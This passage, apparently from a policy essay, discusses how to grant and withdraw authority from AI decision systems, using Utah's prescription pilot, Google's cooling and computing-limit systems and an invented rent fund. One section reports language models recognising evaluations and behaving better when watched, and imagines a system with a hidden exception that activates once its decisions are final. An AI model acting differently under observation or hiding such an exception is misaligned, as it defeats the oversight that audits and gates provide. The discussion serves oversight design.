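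The state refused the next day. The heads of the two state bodies replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They promised that the system would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before entering phase two, when clinicians would review each prescription soon after it was issued. Physician approval addresses the immediate danger, although physicians can miss errors too. But the letter gives no figure for consistent safety, which makes it less helpful for deciding when to enter phase two.

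The two sides also use different baselines. The board compares the system with a physician who reassesses the patient each time. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, in which case a system that asks eight kinds of question may already be more thorough. Both practices may exist in Utah, so whoever sets a gate has to specify which one the system must match.

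The same disagreement affects how much information the system needs. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records. It weighed the advantages of access against the information US clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair way to judge whether the system is worse than current practice, but a patient could reasonably want something better. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the board, later listed better health-record requirements among the improvements to the pilot.

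### The first five months

In the published results for the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of these recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate on the information the system had gathered.

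The 97% figure deserves less weight than the 91%. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first did not agree, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the second physician had also reviewed a sample of the cases where the first agreed, they might have questioned some of those approvals.

The remaining 3% are not necessarily dangerous errors, since a physician may ask for a blood test out of caution. But if there were 180 recommendations (72% of 250), 3% would be only about five cases, so the true rate could be nearly 6%. Fierce Healthcare reports that some patients have renewed two or three prescriptions. Renewals for the same patient rest on much the same medical history, so the state learns less from them than from the same number of renewals for different patients.

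The system escalated the other 28% of requests. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious, so about 9% of all requests went to a physician unnecessarily. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state welcomed this caution in a new system and said of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would save physicians' time but might let through more renewals that should have been stopped. A gate therefore needs separate limits for unnecessary escalations and wrong approvals, and the system would have to pass it again after tuning.

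The State of Utah reported that physician reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a better standard than perfect agreement, which even two good physicians would not reach, but meeting it can't rule out mistakes that the system and the reviewers share. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, so their employer had an interest in the outcome. This does not make the results false, and the state has since started an independent review.

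Other evidence on safety is reassuring but thin. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between the system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measures of them to later phases.

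The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, seven months after launch. By then the state had set up a joint working group with the medical board and removed one drug from the list. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable. Utah's own test for moving to the next phase matters more because federal regulators may not add another. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled no plan to intervene.

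The Utah Department of Commerce describes an agreement with another company, Legion, under which a physician also reviews the first 250 requests. A sample size based on the harm from an error would probably differ between the two companies' products, so the repeated 250 looks more like a convention. In October 2026 the state announced three more health pilots, covering physical therapy plans, acne treatment and prescription renewals. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), all three have phased oversight by clinicians.

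### Adjusting authority continuously

A fixed gate of 299 clean cases holds back a system that has 298. Some researchers would instead use Bayesian updating to raise or lower a system's authority gradually as evidence comes in. The organisation starts with a prior, which is a view of which error rates are plausible, and revises it after every case.

If the invented city starts by treating all error rates as equally plausible, then after 250 clean cases it can be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1.2%, almost exactly the result from the earlier formula. The prior matters more when it includes evidence from elsewhere. If the supplier persuades the city to count 500 clean cases from another fund, the bound falls to 0.4% without the system handling any more local applications. Counting those cases is sensible only if the other fund has similar applicants and rules, because they would make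 up two thirds of the city's evidence.

A city that checks results often and wants to cap the risk of passing a system with a true rate of exactly 1% needs a sequential rule, whether or not it uses Bayesian methods. If it starts with all rates equally plausible and promotes as soon as it is 95% sure, it would pass such a system about 12% of the time within roughly 900 cases. Supporters of Bayesian methods often argue that frequent looks do no harm, because the updated view depends only on the cases and not on when anyone checked them. They are right in the sense that, if the prior accurately describes the systems that suppliers offer, promotions made at 95% certainty will be justified at least 95% of the time.

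Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule that combines an AI recommendation with one from an established process:

final recommendation = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

The weight α runs from 0, where the AI has no influence, to 1, where it decides alone. The rule sets the weight according to the AI's validated record, the uncertainty and the possible consequences. The AI's reported confidence does not count as proof of reliability. The weight also depends on how the evidence may develop, so it can differ from one based only on the latest result.

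The formula suits an investment portfolio, where an organisation can follow 30% of a recommendation, but a rent fund either pays a grant or refuses it. The city could apply the weight to scores used for ranking, or let the system decide 30% of cases. Either way, two households with the same facts might get different results because they applied in different months. Applicants would also find it harder to learn how the fund reached its decision, which they need to know to appeal.

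Dixon tested the rule against five simpler ones in synthetic experiments and replayed it on historical market data. The rule did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the established process did better. This exception matters because the main purpose of a gate is to keep out persistently poor systems.

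*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) identifies a problem, which it calls masking, that also affects fixed gates. When people correct a system's errors, the final results can hide how weak the system is. In the paper's example, a system is right about 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so about 90% of the final results are right. A manager who promotes the system because of the 90% is crediting it with the reviewer's work. Utah should therefore judge the recommendations as they stood before a physician saw them, not the prescriptions that reached pharmacies.

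Azevedo also derives a formula for spreading supervised work across tasks. It gives most of this work to tasks the system gets right about three times in four, and less to tasks it almost always gets right, because review finds few errors there. This may use reviewers efficiently in software development, the paper's main example, but in a rent fund it would assign the most households to the kinds of decision the system gets wrong about a quarter of the time.

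The support for this approach comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow. Like Dixon's results, it does not show how officials, suppliers and applicants behave when a system's authority changes from week to week. The invented city could test such a rule with less effort by running it silently alongside its fixed gate and recording when it would have promoted the system and what errors followed.

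## Stage three: control within fixed limits

A system that passes the last gate enters the control stage, where its decisions take effect without an official's approval. Google has published accounts of two systems that made the move to this stage. One runs the cooling in Google's data centres, and the other decides how much computing capacity the company's programs may use. Both are useful examples of how to set operating limits, although neither chooses between people who need the same thing.

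### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat from a data centre's servers, and their best settings depend on the weather, the load and one another. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described neural networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a building would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the team could rule out settings that would break operating limits. In a live test, the team turned the recommendations on and off and found that following them cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

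At this point the system only gave advice. Jim Gao, who led the energy work at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs a company that sells similar systems, describes the pilot in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. He and the operators thought some of the recommendations had to be wrong, but they tried them anyway and energy use fell. They could do this because the meters soon showed the result and they could change the settings back. An official who doubts a recommendation to refuse a family can't test it in the same way.

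The operators asked for the next step. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Gao recalls operators growing tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes and entering settings by hand. They wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

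Every five minutes, the control system that followed takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how much energy different combinations of settings would use. It discards combinations that would break a safety limit or whose predicted effects are too uncertain, and sends the best of the rest to the data centre. The local control system there checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Google calls these two checks two-layer verification. The second check runs on site, so a fault in the cloud software alone would not remove it.

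If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the equipment makes the change smoothly. Operators can also end AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the ordinary rules that ran it before.

Google also gave the system narrower operating limits than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Google planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. At launch, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical average, and nine months later it used about 30% less. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

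These are Google's own figures, and they compare performance with the past, so changes in weather, load or equipment could explain part of the gain. The published graph plots a trailing twelve-month average, but the system had been in control for only nine months, so months from before the switch may have lowered the early figures. Google used different measures and baselines for the 30% saving under control and the 40% saving under advice, so it doesn't follow that control saved less.

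### Later evidence on cooling

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later made a much better comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They adapted the method to two sites outside Google: a university campus, and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and the existing rules. The researchers ignored the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had improved the existing rules before the test, which made the rules harder to beat.

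The existing rules controlled each building until an operator switched control to the AI. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could find no action that satisfied every limit.

Writing those limits down was difficult. The system had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting plant conditions. Building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old rules broke them too. The researchers found several mistakes by comparing the AI's choices with what the old rules would have done, then worked with Trane, which supplied the building controls, to relax the limits.

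Independent evidence is still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that evidence from real use has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites. The extent of Google's use is also unclear. Data Centre Magazine (January 2026) reported that human operators review and implement the system's recommendations. This conflicts with the 2018 account unless practice differs between sites or Google has moved some of them back to the advisory stage.

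### How Google automated computing limits

Many programs share each of Google's machines, and every job (a running program or service) has a limit on the memory and processor time it may use. Google's software may shut down part of a job that exceeds its memory limit. Engineers who set the limits by hand therefore asked for much more than their jobs needed, and the surplus was wasted. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that now sets many of these limits from each job's past use.

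On average, jobs with manual limits left 46% of their reserved memory unused, or 60% if Google enforced the limit strictly. Jobs under Autopilot's machine-learning method left 23% unused, and about a tenth as many suffered severely from running out of memory as under manual limits. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of all use across Google's machines.

Jobs with manual limits may have been harder to predict in the first place, so the researchers also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average unused memory fell from 75% in the month before the switch to 20% in the month after. This sample leaves out jobs that tried Autopilot and failed, though the researchers believe there were few. They could not run a large randomised trial because the owners of big, important jobs had to agree to any change.

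Google tests each new method for setting limits in the same order. The method first runs on old records. It then runs beside the live system in a tracking stage, where engineers log its recommendations without acting on them. In both phases, engineers examine the jobs on which it did worst, which has exposed bugs that averages would have hidden. Next, the method sets real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster, a group of roughly 10,000 machines. If it fails completely there, other clusters can take over the work. Finally, engineers introduce it one cluster at a time, waiting several hours between clusters so that they can reverse the change if something looks wrong.

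Job owners moved gradually too. A dashboard showed them the limits that Autopilot would have set for their jobs, so it was in effect advisory before it took control. Google then made it the default for new jobs and existing small ones, with plenty of notice and the choice to opt out, and met almost no resistance. Owners could also set upper and lower bounds, or substitute their own method of calculation. Within three months of becoming available, these custom methods were managing 13% of Google's computing resources.

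### What these cases lack

Nobody competes for cooled water in a data centre. Autopilot's decisions are closer to allocation, since raising one job's limit can push less important work off a machine. But the jobs' owners all work for the same company, and a displaced task usually finds another machine within a minute. Google designed its services to keep running through such interruptions, so Autopilot can cause a few while it learns what a job needs. A rent fund can't accept occasional evictions while its system learns.

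Autopilot also has far better information than the rent fund. Once a job has run, the software has a record of how much memory it used and can calculate how well almost any other limit would have worked. Rzadca and colleagues note that this makes their problem considerably easier. The rent fund can observe what happens to a household only under the decision it made.

Consent also works differently. An engineer who opts out of Autopilot barely affects other jobs, while a household that could exempt itself from the fund's rules would take a grant from someone else. The city can therefore copy Google's caps, separate checks and gradual introduction, but it can't treat Google's savings or the lack of resistance there as evidence about rent grants.

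### Operating limits for the rent fund

Suppose the system in the invented fund has passed its gates for checking completeness and approving clear awards, and the largest grant is €3,000. The city might set these operating limits for awards.

| Limit in the invented fund | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | The system may approve a clear award or pass the file to an official, but never refuse | No household loses its home through an automatic refusal |
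| Amount | €1,500 per grant | A single error costs little |
| Daily cap | 10 approvals | A sudden fault can't spend the fund in a day |
| Monthly cap | 100 approvals | A slower fault can't drain the lottery unnoticed |
| Excluded cases | Types with too few cases in the track record, contradictory documents, an eviction due within days | Officials handle what the gate did not test |
| Share kept for officials | 10% of eligible files, drawn at random | The city keeps a comparison group and its staff keep in practice |

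The fund makes about 133 clear awards a month. If 100 of them fall within the limits and officials take 10 of those at random, the system normally approves about 90. The caps are therefore just above normal use. If every approval in a month were wrong, the fund would lose up to €150,000 and 100 of the year's 400 lottery grants. The city can calculate this loss beforehand and decide whether to accept the risk.

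When the system reaches a cap, the remaining files should go to officials. If those files waited for the next month, a household that applied on the 28th would do worse than one in the same circumstances that applied on the 2nd. The city therefore has to keep enough staff to handle them.

Separate payment software should enforce the limits, as the local control system does in Google's data centres. It should keep its own count of approvals, and the AI system should not be able to change the settings. This check is weaker than Google's, where a thermometer can show that a room is too hot. Payment software can confirm that a grant is under €1,500, that it has not already been paid and that the file is not of an excluded type, but it can't check whether the household met the fund's criteria.

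The experience of Luo and colleagues suggests how to draw up the list of excluded types. Officials will struggle to name every unsuitable type of case in advance, but they can recognise an unsuitable case when they see it. The city could show them the files on which they overrode the system during the advisory stage and ask what those files have in common. They might notice, for example, that the system did badly when a tenant sublet a room or when the landlord was a relative. The list will still be incomplete, so the system should also pass any file that looks unlike those in its track record to an official. If two limits conflict, an official should decide.

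### Reasons and appeals

Every letter should tell the household which facts and criteria led to the result, whether software or a person decided, and how to ask for a person to review it. The fund should record the version of the system with each decision. An official who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal quickly enough to prevent an eviction. The city also needs to hold back some grants for successful appeals, perhaps 20 a year in the invented fund, because winning an appeal helps little if the money has run out.

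Appeals reveal only some errors. A household that wrongly receives a grant has no reason to complain, and the households in the lottery can't see their loss. A system that only approves will therefore produce very few appeals, so the city shouldn't take a low number as a sign that the system is working well.

The files kept for officials help fill the gap. The city compares officials' decisions on them with the system's stored results, as it did when it withheld advice. Luo and colleagues alternated days for a similar reason, to learn how the old rules would have performed in the same weather. In the invented fund, officials decide only 10 of these files a month, or 120 a year, so the comparison will reveal a large deterioration but not a small one. Finding small ones requires auditing the system's own decisions.

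### What a 10% audit can miss

In an audit, officials recheck some of the decisions the system has already made. Suppose that, with completeness checks and repeat checks included, the system in the invented fund makes 1,000 decisions a month. Officials recheck 100 of them, chosen at random. If 10 of the 1,000 are bad, the chance that the audit includes none of them is

(900 ÷ 1,000) × (899 ÷ 999) × … × (891 ÷ 991) ≈ 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

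A city that audits one decision in ten could thus easily miss every bad decision in a month with 10 of them. The table shows how the chance of missing them all changes with the number of bad decisions and the size of the audit.

| Bad decisions among 1,000 | Chance that a 10% audit misses all of them | Chance that a 26% audit misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 59% | 22% |
| 10 | 35% | 5% |
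| 30 | 4% | Almost none |

At 15 minutes a file, the larger audit takes 65 hours a month instead of 25. The city could also keep the smaller audit and combine the results across months. If the system makes 10 bad decisions every month, the smaller audit has about a 4% chance of missing all of them for three months, but by then the system will have made 30 bad decisions. The right audit size depends on how much harm the city will accept before it discovers the problem.

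The calculation assumes that officials recognise every bad decision they audit. If they notice only half, then in a month with 10 bad decisions, a 10% audit has about a 60% chance of finding none. As in the advisory stage, officials need the original documents, and planted errors would show how many mistakes they catch.

The city can do much better if it has some idea where errors collect. Suppose all 10 bad decisions are among 20 applications that came through one housing charity on its own form. An audit that takes five files from every form used for 20 or more applications would miss all of them less than 2% of the time. But checking five files from each of 30 groups would already be more work than the 10% audit, so the city has to choose the groups carefully. It should still audit some files purely at random, because problems also arise where nobody expects them.

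If the audit finds one bad decision, auditors should search for others like it. Software tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same conditions occur, so a good log can lead auditors from one misread form to the others. An official's occasional lapses are much harder to trace. Once auditors have found the errors, the city can correct the awards it hasn't yet paid, and the finding may also count towards demoting the system.

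### Applicants who learn the rule

Even a long and accurate record from the advisory stage describes the system under conditions that control may change. Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for cases where acting on a prediction changes what it is trying to predict. The difference between the earlier stages and control is then

error while tracking = average error of the new rule on the cases that arise under the old rule

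error in control = average error of the new rule on the cases that arise under the new rule

The two are equal only if people and outcomes don't respond to the change. Suppose that in the invented fund's tracking year, 1,000 households attach a written notice from their landlord. Without a grant, 400 of them would lose their homes, so households with a notice have a 40% risk. The system learns to give notices a lot of weight. Once it is in control, advice centres notice that applications with a notice tend to succeed, and another 1,000 households ask their landlords for one. Only 100 of these would lose their homes without a grant. The risk among households with a notice is now 500 in 2,000, or 25%, although the software hasn't changed.

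These households may all have told the truth. Some landlords may start formal proceedings earlier because a notice brings in money, so the rule could cause some of the evictions it was meant to prevent. Tenants without an adviser are likely to find out last, and their chances would fall as other people's applications improve.

The city could retrain the system to give notices less weight, but applicants would then respond to the new rule. Theoretical work on performative prediction shows that repeated retraining can settle on a stable rule if people respond only mildly to each change. That rule is accurate for the behaviour it produces, but a different rule might produce better results overall.

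Keeping the criteria secret would slow this down, but it would also deny applicants the reasons they need to appeal. It would favour those with experienced advisers, who see enough results to guess the criteria. A better precaution is to give most weight to facts that the fund can verify and that applicants can't easily change, such as court records. The city should also track how often each kind of document appears. If landlords' notices doubled within a few months, that would be a warning well before eviction figures arrived.

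Data from the old process can be a poor guide to the new one, even if nobody adapts. The rules that first ran the buildings in Luo and colleagues' test nearly always used the same settings. A model trained on that record could predict energy use well from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings, which made it useless for choosing them. The researchers discovered this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as engineers expected. They later trained the model only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules. A rent-fund system could similarly predict evictions well without having learned anything about which households a grant would help, so the city has good reason to keep the lottery running during the control stage.

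### Updates, repeated errors and larger stakes

An updated model starts without a track record. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day and decided whether to use each new version mainly by its score on a large set of automatic tests. That pace was reasonable because they could measure energy use within minutes and hand control back to the old rules. The rent fund may need months to learn that an update has made its decisions worse.

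The city should run a new version silently beside the old one and compare their decisions on the same files. When the new version is wrong about a file, either the old version was wrong too or the two disagreed. Therefore

error rate of the new version ≤ error rate of the old version + rate of disagreement

If the old version's error rate is at most 0.5% and the versions disagree on 1.2% of files, the new version is wrong on at most 1.7%, apart from sampling error. Reviewing the files where they disagree would tighten this limit. If they disagree on 15%, the old version's record helps little, and the new version has to pass the gate on its own.

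This comparison is possible only if the city knows when the system changes. Suppliers of online AI models sometimes update them without the customer doing anything, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. Changes to the application form or the software that reads it also count as changes to the system. In the silent trial on children's kidneys, a different image format made a good model useless.

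Another approach is to have an AI system find a rule and then freeze it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a simple scheduling rule discovered by its AlphaEvolve system had been in use in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A city could similarly ask an AI system to propose a short sorting rule, which officials could read and test before the fund adopted it. The rule might be less accurate than a large model, but it would change only when the city changed it.

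Giving the system control also means that a single error can affect more applications. Suppose eight officials share the invented fund's files and one of them misunderstands a new form. Only about an eighth of the applications on that form are affected, and a colleague may spot the mistake. If the system misreads the form, every application on it is affected. A low average error rate in the past gives little protection, because the record doesn't cover the new form.

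The invented city could follow Google's practice of introducing a change one cluster at a time. It could start with one district, or with a quarter of the eligible files, and add more at intervals. A few hours is long enough to detect a computing fault, but the interval for rent grants should at least be long enough for officials to finish an audit and hear the first appeals, which probably means two or three months.

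The system's performance on small grants is weak evidence of how it will handle large ones. Households that need larger grants have longer arrears and more complicated debts, and applicants have more to gain by forging a document. If the system also gave recommendations on large grants during the advisory stage, those provide some evidence, but officials were still there to stop a forgery. Raising the limit from €1,500 to €3,000 therefore calls for a new gate based on grants of that size.

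Conditions can raise the stakes in the same way. In one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, the AI saved less energy when the weather was hot and the load was high, probably because equipment running near its maximum leaves little to adjust. They also ran most of their tests in the months between seasons. A rent fund's record from an ordinary year may likewise be a poor guide to a winter when a large employer closes. Applications would surge, many of them from people who had never been behind on rent. The caps should stay in place during such a surge, even though the city would most like to lift them then.

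### Systems that recognise a test

A system built on a large language model may recognise when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A fixed formula, such as the UK's liver score, cannot do this because the same inputs always give the same result. In 2025, researchers gave leading language models records from both tests and ordinary use and asked them which were which. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Developers also found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test, and tended to behave better when they did. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test. By early 2026, reviews of AI safety research described the problem as increasingly common.

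These measurements are incomplete. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, and a model that remarks on an artificial situation may still behave as it otherwise would. Most of the tests also used invented scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct, which are easier to recognise as tests than a routine rent application would be.

The tracking stage has an advantage here because it uses real files. The city can make this stage harder to distinguish from live operation by giving the system the same instructions and data in both, with no sign of whether anyone will act on the result. The system is more likely to recognize fictitious applications as tests, so the city should base them on closed cases with the personal details changed.

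Even so, no record can rule the problem out. Imagine one system that always follows the fund's criteria, and another that follows them except under some condition that has never arisen during testing. The second system might favour certain applicants once it had evidence that its decisions were final. Both would produce exactly the same record, so by Bayes' rule

odds of a hidden exception after the record = odds before × (1 ÷ 1)

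The record doesn't change the odds, whether it covers 300 cases or 30,000. More testing helps only if it includes the condition that matters, and possibly nobody knows what that condition is.

The city doesn't have to rule out misconduct by the system if it can limit the damage. It already employs people whose honesty it can't prove, and it protects itself with spending limits and audits. In the control stage, auditors can draw their sample after the decisions are final, so the system can't predict which files they will check. Any misconduct would therefore involve real files that might be audited. If the system made 10 bad decisions a month, a 10% audit would have about a 4% chance of missing all of them over three months. If it instead approved as many wrong awards as it could, the caps would limit it to 50 grants, or €75,000, in five working days.

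This reply is persuasive for small awards, provided that auditors can recognise a bad decision, the system has no access to the audit sample, the log or the caps, and the city can bear the harm. A system that made one bad decision a month would have a 28% chance of going a year without a 10% audit catching any of them. If those decisions were small grants, the fund would lose at most €18,000. If they were refusals, 12 households would go without help they were entitled to, when the invented city was willing to accept only eight wrongful refusals a year.

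## Moving back a stage and withdrawing a system

In the invented fund, moving the system back a stage prevents further mistakes but does not correct those it has already made. A city that calls its AI system reversible may therefore be promising applicants less than they think.

### Authority, decisions and their effects

"Reversible" can describe the system's authority, an individual decision, or the effect of that decision on someone's life.

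| What the city wants to reverse | How it can try, in the invented fund | What it may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| The system's authority | The payment software stops accepting the system's approvals | Little, if officials can still do the work |
| A decision | An official cancels an unpaid award or reopens a file | Grants that other households have already spent |
| The effect on a household | The city pays compensation or finds the family another flat | The original home, or a child's place at a nearby school |

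If a landlord evicts a family whose application the system wrongly marked as incomplete, a grant paid a week later won't undo the eviction.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for online services. If a faulty software release slows down payments, rolling it back removes the cause, but the paper counts the service as recovered only when its performance and queues have returned to an acceptable level. The fund could likewise treat a demotion as unfinished until it has found the affected households and done what it can for them.

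### What the chance to turn back is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that putting off an irreversible choice has extra value when better information is on its way. Someone who builds on a wilderness today can't use what they learn about its value tomorrow. A comparison of average benefits leaves out this extra value, which economists call option value (strictly, quasi-option value).

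Here is a two-year example for the invented city. There is a 70% chance that the system is good, in which case it saves €200,000 a year compared with officials. There is a 30% chance that it is bad and costs €300,000 a year in wrong decisions. The city will know which after one year, whether it lets the system decide or only tracks it. The average gain from using the system without knowing is

0.7 × €200,000 − 0.3 × €300,000 = €50,000 a year

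If the city knows, and uses the system only if it is good, the average gain is 0.7 × €200,000 = €140,000.

| Invented choice | Year one | Year two | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now and dismiss the officials for good | €50,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Track for a year, then decide | €0 | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Hand over now and keep the officials available | €50,000 | €140,000 | €190,000, minus the cost of keeping them |

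Dismissing the officials is the worst of the three choices, although a manager who looks only at the averages would do it because the expected gain is positive in both years. If keeping the officials available costs less than €50,000, the city should hand over now and keep them. If it costs more, the city should wait.

The example assumes that tracking reveals whether the system is good. If the city could find out only by letting the system decide, waiting a year would only postpone the same gamble. As the landlords' notices showed, tracking can't reveal how applicants will respond once the system makes the decisions, so a small live trial that the city can end may be more useful than a longer wait.

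The calculation also leaves out who bears the loss. The option prevents losses in year two, but it doesn't help a household that the system harmed in year one. Waiting can also lead to permanent harm. If the system would have prevented evictions that year, some families lose their homes because the city waited.

### A demotion procedure for the rent fund

The city should write down the triggers for demotion when it writes the gate, along with the stage to which the system will return.

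| Trigger in the invented fund | Where that type of decision goes |
|---|---|
| Three or more bad decisions in a monthly audit of 100 | Tracking |
| One error that could cost a household its home | Tracking |
| Applications rise by half within a month | Advisory, because the track record doesn't cover the surge |
| The supplier changes the system without notice | Tracking, until the new version passes the gate |
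| The log or the spending caps stop working | Off |

Moving a system back one stage is not always the safest choice. If an inaccurate system returns to the advisory stage and officials catch 40% of its bad recommendations, the other 60% still take effect. Officials do better without advice from such a system. The advisory stage suits a system that shows no sign of failing but is operating in conditions in which nobody has tested it.

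*HAIF* has comparable triggers for office teams. A team demotes its AI system at once after a critical error, after two consecutive work cycles with too many errors, or when it has too few people to check the output. Promotion takes at least three to eight cycles, depending on the level. These numbers are the author's estimates, and nobody has yet tested the framework in the field.

A shortage of checkers is an awkward reason to move the rent fund back a stage, because every file taken from the system goes to officials who are already behind. The city needs reserve staff, perhaps people from another department who regularly practise on real files.

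One named official, with a deputy for absences, should be able to order a demotion alone, without calling a meeting or proving a fault. She should not be responsible for the savings the system is meant to produce. HAIF lets any team member order a demotion, which is reasonable for a small team. In a public fund, one demotion can create hundreds of hours of work, so it is better for staff and applicants' advisers to report problems to her directly. She should not have the power to move the system back up. It has to pass the gate again, so nobody can press her into restoring it.

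She then starts a review of earlier decisions. If the log shows when the fault began, such as the day the city introduced a new form, officials recheck every affected file since that date. Otherwise, they should go back further than the last clean audit, because an audit of 100 files can easily miss ten bad decisions in 1,000.

Repayment is harder where people compete for a fixed number of grants. In the earlier invented case, the system wrongly moved 100 borderline households into the clear group, which left 300 grants for the 700 households in the lottery. The city can't identify the 50 households that would otherwise have won. But it can add 50 grants and hold a second draw among the 400 that lost. Each of the 700 then had an overall chance of

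300/700 + (400/700) × (50/400) = 350/700 = 50%

The second draw gives these households exactly the chance they should have had. At €3,000 or less per grant, it costs the city up to €150,000. It comes too late for any household evicted between the two draws, and the city would have to compensate those households separately. The fund should not reclaim grants from the 100 households that gained, since they told the truth and their landlords now have the money.

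Finally, the system's authority should have an expiry date, say 12 months after it passes the gate. On that day, the payment software stops accepting the system's approvals unless the auditor or panel that applied the gate has renewed its authority on fresh evidence. This means someone has to make the case for continuing. Otherwise someone would have to argue for stopping, and the people best placed to do so may have to admit that they were wrong to start. Renewal can still become a formality, so the city should specify what new evidence is required. The date should fall in a quiet month, because a lapse in midwinter would leave officials with too much work and give everyone a reason to renew without examining the evidence.

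### Why moving down needs less evidence

Suppose there is a probability p that the system has developed a serious fault. Demoting a sound system wastes an amount F, and leaving a faulty one in control for another month loses an amount L. Demotion is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + L)

In the invented fund, officials would need about 250 hours to make a month's 1,000 decisions themselves. At €40 an hour, F is €10,000. If the fault would waste €40,000 in grants, the city should demote the system as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. If the fault could waste the full €150,000 that the monthly cap allows, the threshold falls to about 6%. An official who waited until she was 95% sure of a fault, the level the gate required for promotion, would leave the system running even at a 90% chance of a fault.

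Besides wages, F includes the harm a false alarm does to households if officials are slower than the system or make more mistakes. The next table shows how often different triggers would cause a false alarm, assuming a sound system makes bad decisions 0.5% of the time.

| Bad decisions that trigger demotion, in a monthly audit of 100 | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of catching a rise to 2% in the first month | Chance of catching a rise to 5% in the first month |
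|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | Almost certain | 87% | 99% |
| Two or more | 68% | 60% | 96% |
| Three or more | 16% | 32% | 88% |

The strictest trigger would demote a system that works well nearly every year, often several times, and staff would soon stop taking the trigger seriously. Requiring three bad decisions avoids most false alarms, but in the first month it usually misses a rise in bad decisions to 2%. The city could have officials audit another 100 files within days of finding two bad decisions, and demote the system if they find a third in either batch.

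### Trials that stopped while they were small

Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check after a short live trial. The city began designing the system in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes unusually thorough preparation. The model left out gender, nationality and age, and the city tested it for bias and consulted outside bodies. But a council representing benefit recipients asked the city to drop the experiment in March 2022.

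The city first ran the model on applications it received between April 2021 and March 2022. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, investigators rechecked the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western nationalities. After the city adjusted the training data, the gap nearly disappeared.

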